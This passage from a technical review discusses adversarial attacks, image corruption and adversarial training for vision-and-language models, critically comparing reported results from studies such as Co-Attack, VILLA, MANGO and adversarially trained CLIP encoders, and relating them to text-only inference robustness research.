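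Both LXMERT and VisualBERT appear to fail often under a white-box attack. The study is too uneven to establish which is more robust, or to confirm the researchers' inference, based on two models of each design, that two-stream models depend more on words.

### Changing one input or both

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an attack is more effective when it changes both the image and the text. ALBEF and TCL share an architecture that merges image and text in a joint encoder, but they differ in their pre-training tasks. CLIP encodes image and text separately and compares the resulting vectors. In caption retrieval, the model must rank a correct caption first for a photograph. In visual entailment, it decides whether a statement follows from a picture. The table gives success rates for attacks that can change each pixel by at most 2/255 and the text by one word.

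| Task and model | Word only | Picture only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption retrieval, ALBEF | 7.7% | 60.0% | 65.7% |
| Caption retrieval, CLIP with patches | 19.6% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Visual entailment, ALBEF | 33.2% | 42.3% | 52.7% |
| Visual entailment, TCL | 37.2% | 32.9% | 49.9% |

Changing both inputs works best in every row, but the gain over the better single change is much less than the sum of the two. The researchers' explanation is that the two changes can work against each other. Each one moves the model's joint vector for the image and text in some direction. If both moves have length 1 and the angle between them is β, the combined move has length

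√(2 + 2 cos β)

If two changes each move the vector by a length of 1, their combined move has a length of 2 when they point the same way and 1.41 when they are at right angles. When they are 150° apart, the length is 0.52, so the two changes together move the vector less than either would alone.

Co-Attack uses the changed text to compute the change to the picture, so that the two changes reinforce each other. In a second entailment test, which targeted the models' output scores, changing the picture alone succeeded against ALBEF in 77.3% of cases, changing both inputs independently in 70.6%, and Co-Attack in 79.3%. The corresponding rates against TCL were 72.5%, 66.5% and 76.4%. A test that changes both inputs without coordinating them can therefore make a model look more robust than a test that changes only the picture.

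How much coordination helps depends on the task. Against CLIP with patches, it raised the success rate on caption retrieval from 64.0% to 73.8%. With ALBEF on COCO photographs, uncoordinated changes did slightly better than coordinated ones at caption retrieval (60.5% against 58.8%), although Zhang and colleagues state that Co-Attack outperforms all the baselines.

### Transfer between models

White-box attacks require unusual access to the model. Lu and colleagues therefore computed changes on one model and tried them on others, again limiting image changes to 2/255 and text changes to one word. The table gives attack success rates on caption retrieval for changes computed on ALBEF.

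| What changes | ALBEF itself | TCL | CLIP, patches | CLIP, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 52.5% | 3.1% | 9.0% | 10.3% |
| One word only | 11.6% | 12.6% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Both, independently | 65.7% | 17.6% | 31.2% | 32.8% |
| Both, Co-Attack | 77.2% | 15.2% | 23.6% | 25.1% |
| Both, Set-level Guidance Attack | 97.2% | 45.4% | 33.4% | 34.9% |

Co-Attack perturbations computed on ALBEF lose most of their effect on other models, including TCL, which has the same architecture. Lu and colleagues trace about half of these failures to images having several correct captions. A perturbation that moves an image away from one caption in ALBEF can leave it close to another in TCL. Their method moves the image away from all of its captions at once and uses several image sizes, which raises the success rate on TCL from 15.2% to 45.4%.

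The attack's success rate on CLIP overstates how well it transfers between models. On the patch-based version of CLIP, replacing one word in the caption succeeds in 29.3% of cases, and the full method, which also alters the image, adds only 4 points. A replaced word can mislead any model that reads it and may change what the caption means, so its success is hardly evidence that the models share a weakness. The adversarial image perturbations transfer fairly well from ALBEF to the related model TCL, but barely at all to CLIP.

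*VQAttack* (2024) extends the idea to visual question answering (VQA). It uses a pre-trained model to compute changes to images and questions, tests them on five VQA models, and reports better transfer than earlier methods on two datasets.

The evidence on transfer to region-feature models comes from Guan and colleagues, who applied changes computed on ViLT to VisualBERT and changes computed on VLE to LXMERT. The attacks succeeded 80.8% of the time on VisualBERT and 82.6% on LXMERT. The VisualBERT rate is higher than the 76.5% of the direct attack. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without, so the direct attack must have been well short of the worst case. The transferred examples also had up to three replaced words, so the rates don't show how much effect a perturbed image alone has after it passes through a different model's detector.

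### Corruption and distraction in current models

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. It used 42 image changes at three severities each and seven that have no severity levels, such as flipping the picture, for 133 settings in total. The main results cover nine of the models on 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which requires more reasoning.

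On MMBench, between 64% and 90% of the low-severity image changes lowered a model's score by at most one point, depending on the model. The mild changes that did more harm were mostly spatial. Mild "glass blur", which displaces pixels locally, lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while a severe reduction in brightness lowered them by only 1.6. The worst setting for each model lowered its score by between 26 and 34 points, with the largest losses coming from resampling and geometric distortion. How bad an image looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how much it will lower these models' scores.

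Saxena and colleagues also compare each loss with what the model gains from having the picture at all:

relative corruption error = accuracy lost to the corruption / (accuracy with clean picture − accuracy with no picture)

Molmo2-8B scores 88.4% on MMBench with the picture and 40.0% without it. The most damaging corruption lowers its score by 33.9 points, which is 70% of the 48.4 points it gains from the picture. This percentage is much less reliable on MMMU-Pro, where some models gain only about 7 points from the picture, so a few more or fewer correct answers change it considerably.

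The researchers call vertical flips and inverted colours trivial changes with catastrophic effects, but the changes are not trivial when they alter the correct answer to a question. Turning a picture upside down can reverse the answer to a question about which object is above another, and inverting the colours changes the answer to a question about colour. Some of the measured loss may come from answers that are correct for the altered picture.

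Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, asked whether models trained to reason at length are more robust. Under ordinary corruption, the reasoning models behaved much like the models they were built from. Among questions that both answered correctly with clean images, the two were either both right or both wrong on the corrupted version in 91.1% of cases.

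The difference appeared with 506 pictures. An image editor had added true but irrelevant information to each one without changing the right answer, and human experts checked every picture.

| Model | Clean | With distraction | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |
| Five reasoning models built on it | 71.9–83.4% | 61.3–75.3% | 8.1–12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
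| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 |

All six reasoning models lost more than the model they were built from. The gap between the two Qwen3-VL models is only about 14 questions, but chance is unlikely to explain why all six differences go in the same direction. Sun and colleagues found that wrong answers often referred to the added information and treated it as evidence. Because blur removes evidence from a picture while a distraction adds something to reason about, testing a model on one is a poor substitute for testing it on the other.

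### Perturbed pictures and newer models

In large generative models, an attacker can target the image encoder alone. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues, 2023) reports such attacks on LLaVA-1.5, BLIP2 and InstructBLIP. Under one standard attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the accuracy of LLaVA's encoder at recognising the main object fell from 89.2% to 31.0%. LLaVA's accuracy on VQA v2 fell less, from 78.4% to 64.4%.

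The attack targeted the main object in each picture, and the language model did not repair the damage, but many questions were about something else, such as whether it was sunset. Losses were largest on questions about the object or its colour. LLaVA lost only 3 points on a science dataset, where the text alone is often enough to answer the question. A small loss under an attack that is not tailored to the question is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

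Attacks on the encoder still work on more recent models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) uses such an attack and concludes that current vision-language models remain vulnerable to perturbed images. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) covers closed models, whose weights an attacker can't inspect. It gives examples of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 misdescribing a perturbed picture through their ordinary web interfaces. In one, the models describe tools instead of the dog in the original photograph. These examples were picked as illustrations, so they show that such failures still occur in widely used models, but not how often.

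## Adversarial training on embeddings

The standard defence against adversarial perturbations is adversarial training. At each step, the training program computes a small change to the input that raises the model's loss, and the model learns to give the right answer despite the change. Image classifiers trained this way usually resist attacks better but do worse on ordinary pictures. In 2020, two related methods instead used this procedure to make vision-and-language transformers generalise better. Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced VILLA in *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*, and Li, Gan and Liu followed with MANGO. Neither group tested its models against an actual attack.

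Both methods perturb embeddings, the vectors that the transformer receives for words and image regions, rather than pixels or words. Training on perturbed pixels had usually reduced accuracy on clean images, and Gan and colleagues cared about final accuracy, not producing realistic adversarial images. Words can't change by a small amount, so an attacker has to replace a word or a piece of one, and it was unclear how to do this without changing the meaning. A word's vector can move slightly in any direction. The new vector may not correspond to any real word, which would make it useless to an attacker but doesn't matter in training.

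### The min-max objective

VILLA trains the model to minimise the average of this quantity over the training examples:

L(f(v, w), y) + max L(f(v + δ, w), y) + max L(f(v, w + η), y) + α R

with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and ‖η‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, v the region features, w the word vectors and y the right answer. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives y a low probability. The perturbation δ changes the region features and η changes the word vectors, and neither may be longer than ε. Each "max" is an inner search for the perturbation within that limit that raises the loss most, while the outer training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss. The two perturbations are in separate terms, so the model never receives both at once.

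R keeps the predictions on clean and perturbed inputs close, and α sets how much this counts. If p is the model's set of answer probabilities on the clean input and q the set on the perturbed one, R contains the largest value of

KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)

for each of the two inputs, where KL is the divergence that Frank and colleagues used to compare object predictions. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on the clean input and 0.6 on the perturbed one, and "no" the rest. It still answers "yes", but the sum is 0.54, so training penalises the loss of confidence. The sum is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

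### How VILLA trains

The training program can't find the worst perturbation exactly, so it approaches it in small steps. For the region features, it does the following:

1. It starts with a small random δ.
2. It runs the model and computes the gradient, the direction in which a change to the features would raise the loss fastest.
3. It moves δ a fixed distance in that direction.
4. If δ is now longer than ε, it shrinks δ back to length ε.

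Suppose the features have only two numbers, the gradient is (3, 4), the step size is 0.1 and ε is 0.15. For simplicity, δ starts at zero. The first step gives δ = (0.06, 0.08), which has length 0.1. If the gradient stays the same, the second step gives (0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.2, so the program shrinks it to (0.09, 0.12) to bring its length down to ε. The program perturbs the word vectors separately in the same way and leaves the position vectors unchanged.

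Gan and colleagues use three steps. Each step also produces a gradient for the model's weights. The program averages all three gradients, rather than discarding the first two, and updates the weights once. This "free" strategy comes from earlier work, including FreeLB, VILLA's text-only predecessor. Training still takes about three times as much computation as usual.

VILLA applies the procedure in both pre-training and fine-tuning. UNITER's base version has 200,000 pre-training steps. VILLA keeps the first 100,000 ordinary and makes the rest adversarial, using the masked-word and image-text matching tasks. The average score over six standard tasks was 78.06 for UNITER, 78.57 with adversarial pre-training only, 78.88 with adversarial fine-tuning only, and 79.21 with both. Adversarial fine-tuning therefore helps more than adversarial pre-training, and it takes much less compute.

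Perturbing both inputs helps only slightly more than perturbing one. On VQA v2, VILLA's base version scores 73.50% with perturbed words only, 73.50% with perturbed region features only, and 73.59% with both.

### How MANGO trains

MANGO replaces the step-by-step search with a second, much smaller neural network, the noise generator. The generator takes random numbers z and turns them into a perturbation g(z), which the program scales to a length of 1. Its training aims to raise the same kind of loss that the main model's training aims to lower. For the image, the objective is

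min over the model, max over the generator: L(f(v, w), y) + β [L(f(v + g(z), w), y) + KL terms]

where β is a weight and the KL terms compare clean and perturbed predictions as in VILLA. A second generator does the same for words.

VILLA computes a new perturbation for each example. MANGO's generator does not take the image or question as input, so it must learn noise that degrades the model's performance across examples. MANGO needs no repeated gradient steps, and Li, Gan and Liu measured 1.44 seconds per training step, compared with 1.92 for VILLA.

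The generator, a network of a few layers, can get stuck while the large model adapts to its noise. The program therefore discards the generator periodically, usually every 400 training steps, and trains a new one from scratch against the current model. Keeping the same generator throughout lowered accuracy on VQA-LOL from 56.6% to 54.6%, and dropping the KL terms had the same effect.

MANGO also masks its inputs at random, setting the features of some image regions to zero and inserting mask symbols into the question. It does this because question length and the number of visible regions differ between the training data and several of the robustness benchmarks, and adversarial noise changes neither.

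### Results by type of robustness

The first three columns of results are for base-size models. VILLA includes adversarial pre-training, while MANGO here starts from ordinary UNITER weights and is used only in fine-tuning. Flips are inconsistent pairs of answers, so lower is better.

| Type | Benchmark | UNITER | VILLA | MANGO | LXMERT | LXMERT with MANGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | VQA-Rephrasings | 64.56 | 65.35 | 65.80 | 67.20 | 68.61 |
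| Reasoning | VQA-LOL Compose | 54.54 | 54.90 | 56.22 | 49.34 | 53.83 |
| Reasoning | VQA-LOL Supplement | 50.00 | 56.17 | 56.49 | 47.33 | 53.54 |
| Reasoning | VQA-Introspect, both right | 56.80 | 58.29 | 58.33 | – | – |
| Reasoning | GQA | 59.99 | 60.26 | 60.65 | 59.78 | 60.06 |
| Edited pictures | IV-VQA, flips | 8.47 | 7.07 | 7.32 | – | – |
| Edited pictures | CV-VQA, flips | 40.67 | 38.28 | 38.11 | – | – |
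| Shifted answers | VQA-CP v2 | 46.93 | 46.39 | 47.52 | – | – |
| Shifted answers | GQA-OOD | 53.43 | 54.11 | 55.15 | 53.86 | 54.94 |
| Ordinary test | VQA v2 | 72.70 | 73.59 | 73.24 | 72.31 | 72.70 |

Most of the changes are between half a point and two and a half points. The exception is VQA-LOL Supplement, which accounts for more than a third of MANGO's average gain over UNITER and over two fifths of VILLA's. All its questions are yes/no, so even after a gain of 6 points, the models are not far above guessing. LXMERT starts below 50%, and Jensen and Plank found that it answers "no" too often to composed questions. Training with noise could weaken such a bias without teaching the model anything about "and" or "or", and overall accuracy can't distinguish the two effects. By comparison, when Gokhale and colleagues trained LXMERT on composed questions, its accuracy on Compose rose to 85.0%.

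MANGO makes UNITER more accurate on reworded questions but only slightly more consistent across the rewordings. CS(4), the share of question groups in which UNITER answers all four versions correctly, rises from 56.3% to 59.0%. The drop from CS(1) to CS(4) shrinks from 15.0 to 13.7 points.

LXMERT gains 1.08 points on GQA-OOD. The test has about 3,000 questions, so each score has a sampling error of about 0.9 points. The comparison is somewhat more precise because both versions answer the same questions, but a gain of this size could still be partly chance.

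Gan and colleagues applied VILLA to LXMERT only during fine-tuning, because adversarial pre-training takes so long, and tested it only on standard benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 72.5% to 73.2% on VQA v2's standard test set, from 60.3% to 61.1% on GQA's, and from 74.8% to 75.7% on the public NLVR2 test set. On VQA and GQA, VILLA lowered accuracy on the training questions but raised it on the validation questions, which suggests that the noise reduces overfitting. This would also explain why VILLA improves accuracy on clean data, unlike most adversarial training on pixels.

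### Separating noise from masking

Li, Gan and Liu trained UNITER's base version with parts of MANGO switched off. "Random noise" means ordinary Gaussian noise, with no generator.

| Changed input | Method | Rephrasings | Compose | Supplement | IV-VQA flips | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.56 | 54.54 | 50.00 | 8.47 | 47.29 |
| Image | Random noise | 65.17 | 54.46 | 50.68 | 8.45 | 47.29 |
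| Image | Learned noise | 65.42 | 54.59 | 52.54 | 7.52 | 47.38 |
| Image | Learned noise, masking | 65.51 | 56.67 | 55.20 | 7.39 | 47.51 |
| Words | Random noise | 64.73 | 53.66 | 54.59 | 8.46 | 46.59 |
| Words | Learned noise | 65.36 | 54.12 | 52.95 | 7.99 | 47.09 |
| Words | Learned noise, masking | 65.63 | 55.79 | 56.54 | 7.53 | 47.45 |
| Both | Learned noise, masking | 65.80 | 56.22 | 56.49 | 7.32 | 47.52 |

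Learned noise accounts for most of the gain on reworded questions. It also accounts for at least half of the reduction in flips on edited pictures, while random noise achieves almost none. On Compose, the whole gain comes from masking, since learned noise alone leaves the score roughly unchanged or slightly lower. On Supplement, noise and masking contribute about equally.

For words on Supplement, random noise scores 54.59% and learned noise 52.95%, contrary to Li, Gan and Liu's statement that learned noise improves on random noise throughout.

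The MANGO paper attributes the effect of masking to question length. Training questions average 6.2 words, compared with 12.1 for Compose questions and 15.2 for Supplement questions, and inserted mask symbols make the training questions longer. If this is right, part of MANGO's "reasoning" gain has little to do with logic or adversarial training. But length can't be the whole explanation, because masking image regions doesn't lengthen the question. On Compose, masking still adds 2.1 points when the method changes only the image, compared with 1.7 when it changes only the words.

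The experiment has no version with masking alone, so it doesn't show whether masking would work as well without noise. Adding masking to VILLA gains only 0.1 points on Rephrasings and roughly half a point on VQA-LOL.

### How universal the gain is

VILLA doesn't show the "universal performance lift" that Li, Gan and Liu claim for MANGO. On VQA-CP v2, VILLA's base version scores 46.39% against UNITER's 46.93%, and the large version 49.10% against 50.98%. The large version also flips more often than UNITER on CV-VQA, 37.6% against 36.7%. Small perturbations don't change which answers are common in the training data, so it's unsurprising that VILLA fails to counter a shift in the answer distribution.

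MANGO improves UNITER on every benchmark and at both sizes, but some of the gains are too small to trust individually. On VQA-CP v2, the base version gains 0.59 points over the baseline in the main results (46.93%) but only 0.23 points over the baseline in the ablation (47.29%). The two baselines differ by 0.36 points, which is more than the smaller gain.

MANGO's base version also has two reported accuracies on GQA-OOD, 55.15% in the main results and 54.47% in a more detailed table. Only the lower figure fits the separate accuracies for common and rare answers (57.07% and 50.24%), so the gain over UNITER is probably 1.0 point, not 1.7.

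Neither study reports repeated runs. Bugliarello and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 0.3 points between fine-tuning runs that differed only in the random seed. If the same holds here, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so a gain of 0.2 or 0.6 points is weak evidence of a real effect. Gains on all ten benchmarks are better evidence than any single small gain, because they would be very unlikely without a real effect.

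However, tuning could also push every result in the same direction. Li, Gan and Liu chose different settings for different benchmarks. The masking rate for words in the base model is 15% for Rephrasings, 45% for VQA-LOL and 60% for VQA-CP v2. They also turned the KL terms off for VQA-CP v2, and they report that training is sensitive to the masking rates. Rephrasings, VQA-LOL and the edited pictures all use the same VQA v2 training questions, so they could have tested a single model on all three. The results show that some version of MANGO helps on each benchmark, but not that one trained model is more robust in every respect.

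On IV-VQA, MANGO reduces flips but also slightly lowers accuracy, from 83.4% to 82.7% for the base version and from 85.9% to 84.1% for the large one.

The evidence that MANGO helps with shifted answers is stronger in other configurations. On VQA-CP v2, it gains 1.8 points with the large model, and 2.2 points over VILLA when it starts from VILLA's adversarially pre-trained base weights. But MANGO's best score of 52.8% is far below the 69.5% of MUTANT, which adds training data designed for that benchmark.

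### Adversarial training of newer image encoders

Many large vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder, and recent adversarial training mostly aims to protect this encoder against perturbed pixels. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) calls adversarial training during pre-training computationally intensive, citing VILLA as an example, and describes fine-tuning the encoder as requiring less computation.

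Two common methods fine-tune CLIP on perturbed ImageNet photographs. TeCoA trains the encoder to match each perturbed photograph with the text of its correct label. FARE trains it to produce nearly the same features for a perturbed photograph as the original encoder does for the clean one. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared both with ΔCLIP, an encoder they trained adversarially from scratch on web data. The table gives VQA v2 accuracy for LLaVA with each encoder.

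| Encoder | Clean | Perturbed, 4/255 | Perturbed, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 61.8% | 31.3% | 22.4% |
| FARE | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP, LLaVA also trained on perturbed pictures | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

Fine-tuning lowers clean accuracy by 5 to 10 points. The drop is larger on questions that require reading text in the picture, where LLaVA's accuracy falls from 37.0% to 26.2% with FARE and to 19.5% with TeCoA.

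ΔCLIP has a larger encoder than CLIP, takes higher-resolution input and was trained on different data, which may explain why adversarial training does not appear to lower its score. In a second comparison, Wang and colleagues gave ordinary CLIP the same resolution, and it scored 76.6% against ΔCLIP's 75.9%. CLIP's encoder was still smaller, so adversarial training may lower the score by more than this 0.7-point difference. Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a large cluster of specialised chips.

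Training LLaVA itself on perturbed pictures brings back the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. Training with perturbations of up to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 5 points (last row of the table). With a limit of 4/255, clean accuracy is 73.8%. *AdPO* (2025) also reports that larger perturbations in training improve robustness but often reduce performance on clean data. When Wang and colleagues tried this kind of training with ordinary CLIP, the model broke down completely.

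Resistance to adversarial perturbations also doesn't carry over to other kinds of robustness. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) measures how far LLaVA's captioning score falls between the mildest and most severe levels of 15 corruptions. The score falls further with FARE than with ordinary CLIP for 13 of them. For fog, it falls by 14% with CLIP and 84% with FARE. A larger encoder, trained adversarially on web data, loses 57% with fog but does better than CLIP with JPEG compression and some kinds of noise. FARE also lowers LLaVA's average score from 86.3 to 77.7 on a test of whether named objects are present in an image. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) finds that adversarially trained CLIP does worse than ordinary CLIP in most of its tests on natural variation, which include visual question answering.

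The loss of clean accuracy may be partly avoidable. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, replaced CLIP's layers one after another with those of its FARE version. Replacing only the first layer, which turns pixels into vectors, raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0% on one dataset, and also replacing the first attention layer raised it to 80.7%. FARE's first layer suppresses fine detail, where most of the adversarial noise is. On a dataset unrelated to FARE's training photographs, replacing deeper layers gradually lowered both clean accuracy and robustness.

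Nie and colleagues keep CLIP's weights frozen, filter the picture and fix part of the first attention layer's output. Their method beats FARE by an average of 10.8 points on clean pictures and 4.4 points under attack across 16 image-classification datasets. They report that it also works with LLaVA and Qwen-VL. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) instead changes the training data to perturbed web pictures with their captions, and reports better robustness than earlier fine-tuning methods. One of its encoders still falls from 56.1% on clean pictures to 35.1% under perturbations of only 1/255.

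VILLA and MANGO perturbed both text and images, but *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) was the first to adversarially fine-tune CLIP's text encoder. It makes the text and image encoders robust separately, which leaves open whether an attack that coordinates changes to both inputs would still succeed. Zhang and colleagues found that coordinated attacks were more effective than separate ones against several undefended models.

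## How this work relates to robustness research on text-only models

VILLA's training procedure came from FreeLB, a method for text-only models, and several tests of vision-and-language transformers are also based on text-only tests. Many of those text-only tests come from natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither.

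### Answering from half of the input

A hypothesis-only baseline classifies the hypothesis without the premise. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained such a model on ten datasets. On six of them, it beat always guessing the most common label. On SNLI, whose premises are photo captions, it scored 69.0%, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label.

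Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67.0% on SNLI with a classifier that looks only at single words and pairs of adjacent words in the hypothesis. They trace this to how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For a contradiction, workers often used a negation or mentioned a cat, probably because many of the captions used as premises were about dogs. For a hypothesis that follows from the premise, they might replace "dog" with "animal". Models that received the premise also benefited from these patterns. The best of three scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set but 72.7% on the items that the simple classifier got wrong.

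The question-only baseline predates these two 2018 studies. *VQA* (2015), which introduced the first VQA dataset, reported that a question-only model scored 50.4% and that adding the image raised this to 57.8%. On yes/no questions, the image added only 2 points. People guessing without the photograph did worse than a simple question-only model on many types of question. On "how many" questions, they scored 30.5% and the model scored 43.8%. The model had learned which answers were common in the dataset, which people couldn't know.

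The patterns in SNLI and VQA have different origins. SNLI's workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, so the collection method left traces in the wording. Nobody assigned answers in advance for VQA, and its patterns partly reflect the world (most bananas are yellow) and partly what people choose to ask. Poliak and colleagues think a model may be justified in using such knowledge of the world, but not in using accidental regularities in the data.

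Adding an image also made it easier to balance a dataset. Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting the easy items creates new patterns. If all contradictions containing "no" are removed, the word then indicates one of the other two labels. They suggest balancing such patterns across labels instead. VQA v2 does something similar by pairing images that give the same question different answers, so a model that ignores the image can't normally get both right.

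Researchers still use hypothesis-only models to reduce bias in training. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) builds one from ELECTRA, a text transformer. Product-of-experts training uses the same idea as the simplest ensemble for VQA-CP.

### Tests of specific behaviours

CARETS is modelled on CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) and adapted from software testing. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains that CheckList includes minimum functionality tests, which are sets of simple examples of one behaviour, as well as invariance and directional tests. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

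CARETS uses invariance and directional tests, but the image makes the right answer harder to know than in text-only testing. Someone testing a sentiment classifier can write "The food was not good" and know the label. The answer to "Are there any apples?" depends on the photograph, so CARETS relies on GQA's scene graphs. If a graph omits an object, the expected answer can be wrong.

HANS, from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), tests for shortcuts in text inference. One shortcut is to assume that a hypothesis follows if all its words appear in the premise. This fails for the premise "The judge who saw the lawyer left" and the hypothesis "The lawyer left". BERT and other models trained on a standard inference dataset did very poorly on such items.

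An image has no words to overlap with the question, but a model can still take a shortcut by linking a word in the question to an object in the image. In VQA-CE, for example, the word "sport" and a visible racket together suggest "tennis". Winoground is closer to HANS, since its paired captions contain the same words in a different order. But a model can fail on Winoground because it doesn't recognise what is in the picture, so a low score there is weaker evidence of trouble with word order than a low score on HANS.

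Text-only models also have trouble with negation. *Adversarial NLI* includes results for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on a set of stress tests for inference. After training on all the available data, RoBERTa scored about 62% on negation and 66% to 67% on word overlap, but 86% to 88% on spelling errors and long inputs. The extra adversarial data raised its score on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, but its scores on negation and word overlap hardly changed. LXMERT's failure on negated questions is more extreme, but images can't be the only reason.

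### Comparing AdVQA with Adversarial NLI

Sheng and colleagues compare their validated error rate of 37.69% with the 9.52% for text inference and conclude that models are much easier to fool in VQA, but the details make this comparison much less clear.

| | AdVQA | *Adversarial NLI*, round 1 | *Adversarial NLI*, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked model | MoViE+MCAN | BERT-Large | BERT-Large, then groups of RoBERTa models |
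| Error rate before validation | 43.7% | 29.7% | 18.5% |
| Error rate after validation | 37.7% | 18.3% | 9.5% |
| Average tries | 5.25 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| Average time per validated success | 226 s | 199 s | 283 s |

The 9.52% is an average over three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers had trained the attacked models on the questions from earlier rounds. MoViE+MCAN had no such training, so the first round, with 18.3%, is the better comparison. This change alone reduces the ratio between the two error rates from four to two.

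AdVQA's workers could also learn more about the model they attacked, because they always faced the same copy of MoViE+MCAN. In the later rounds of text inference, the program picked one of several RoBERTa models at random for each turn, to stop workers from exploiting the quirks of any one model.

The answer spaces are very different too. Inference has three labels, one of which is always correct, so a model that guesses is right a third of the time. A VQA model chooses among thousands of answers, and some correct answers aren't on its list. AdVQA's workers could ask any valid question about the picture, including one that required counting or reading. The inference workers had to write a hypothesis that fitted an assigned label, and validation removed about half of their apparent successes, compared with 14% for AdVQA.

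The difference in difficulty looks much smaller when measured by tries and times than by error rates. Tries and times are also inexact, because the studies set different limits on tries, and the first round of text inference allowed only five per passage.

The image is probably not the main reason for the gap in error rates. Sheng and colleagues note that workers claimed to fool text-only question-answering models in 44.0% of attempts for RoBERTa and 47.1% for BERT, about the same as the 43.7% in AdVQA. These tasks are more alike because both require the model to produce an answer rather than choose one of three labels, although some of the claimed successes may be invalid.

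A fairer comparison is how much each model gains from its second input. On the second and third rounds of text inference, RoBERTa scored 48.9% and 44.4% with the premise, and 46.3% and 42.8% when trained and tested without it. On AdVQA, VisualBERT beats question-only BERT by less than two points. In both cases, selecting examples that a model with both inputs got wrong removes much of the second input's advantage.

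Retraining seems to help far more in text inference than in visual question answering. RoBERTa's accuracy on the second-round test questions rose from 25.4% with standard training data to 48.9% after the researchers added an older fact-checking dataset and the adversarial questions from all three rounds. LXMERT gained about 5 points from similar training on Adversarial VQA. But a version of RoBERTa that saw only the hypotheses also improved, from 29.4% to 46.3%, so much of RoBERTa's gain may have come from patterns in how workers wrote them.

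### Word substitution and adversarial training

TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), finds the words that most affect a model's prediction and replaces them with near-synonyms until the prediction changes. BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to propose replacements that fit the sentence. Both attacks succeeded against fine-tuned BERT models.

When an attacker replaces a word in the input to a vision-and-language model, the new word has to fit the image as well as the sentence. The attacker can also make tiny changes to the image's pixels. When Zhang and colleagues attacked ALBEF on caption retrieval, slight pixel changes worked far better than replacing one word. Changing both inputs requires coordinating the two changes, which isn't necessary when attacking a text-only model.

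FreeLB (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) perturbs word vectors during fine-tuning and raised BERT's average score on a set of text tasks by about one point. VILLA's fine-tuning stage alone gave UNITER a gain of similar size, though on different tasks. Both gains are in ordinary accuracy and don't show that the models resist TextFooler or Co-Attack.

### Pre-training and unfamiliar data

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared pre-trained text transformers with older models on test data that differed from the training data. The transformers lost much less accuracy. More varied pre-training data could also improve robustness, but larger models weren't necessarily more robust.

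The effect of image-text pre-training is more mixed. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues found that it usually improves accuracy, but the gain is not consistently larger on unfamiliar datasets than on familiar ones. UNITER's lead over the older BAN is also much larger on common answers than on rare ones.

These results are consistent with those of Hendrycks and colleagues, because the models that Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues compared already had whatever robustness comes from BERT's language pre-training. In Jolly and Kapoor's more direct comparison, starting LXMERT from BERT's weights narrowed the gap between original and reworded questions at least as much as LXMERT's own pre-training did. This may be partly because LXMERT's pre-training images had limited variety.

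### What an image adds

Text inference models can also ignore one of their inputs, as hypothesis-only baselines show. A premise can also correct an expectation that the hypothesis creates. But the premise and hypothesis are both text and go through the same kind of processing, so a model can compare them partly by matching words. A vision-and-language transformer has to learn which visual features correspond to which words.

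If a vision-and-language model has learned this, it can check its language priors against the image, whereas a text-only model can check them only if someone describes the facts in words. But an image doesn't guarantee that the model will correct the prior, as LXMERT's answers about unusually coloured objects showed.

The object detector has no real counterpart in text-only models. A tokenizer may split a rare word awkwardly, but it still passes the pieces to the model, whereas a detector can omit an object.

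### Replacing the picture with a description

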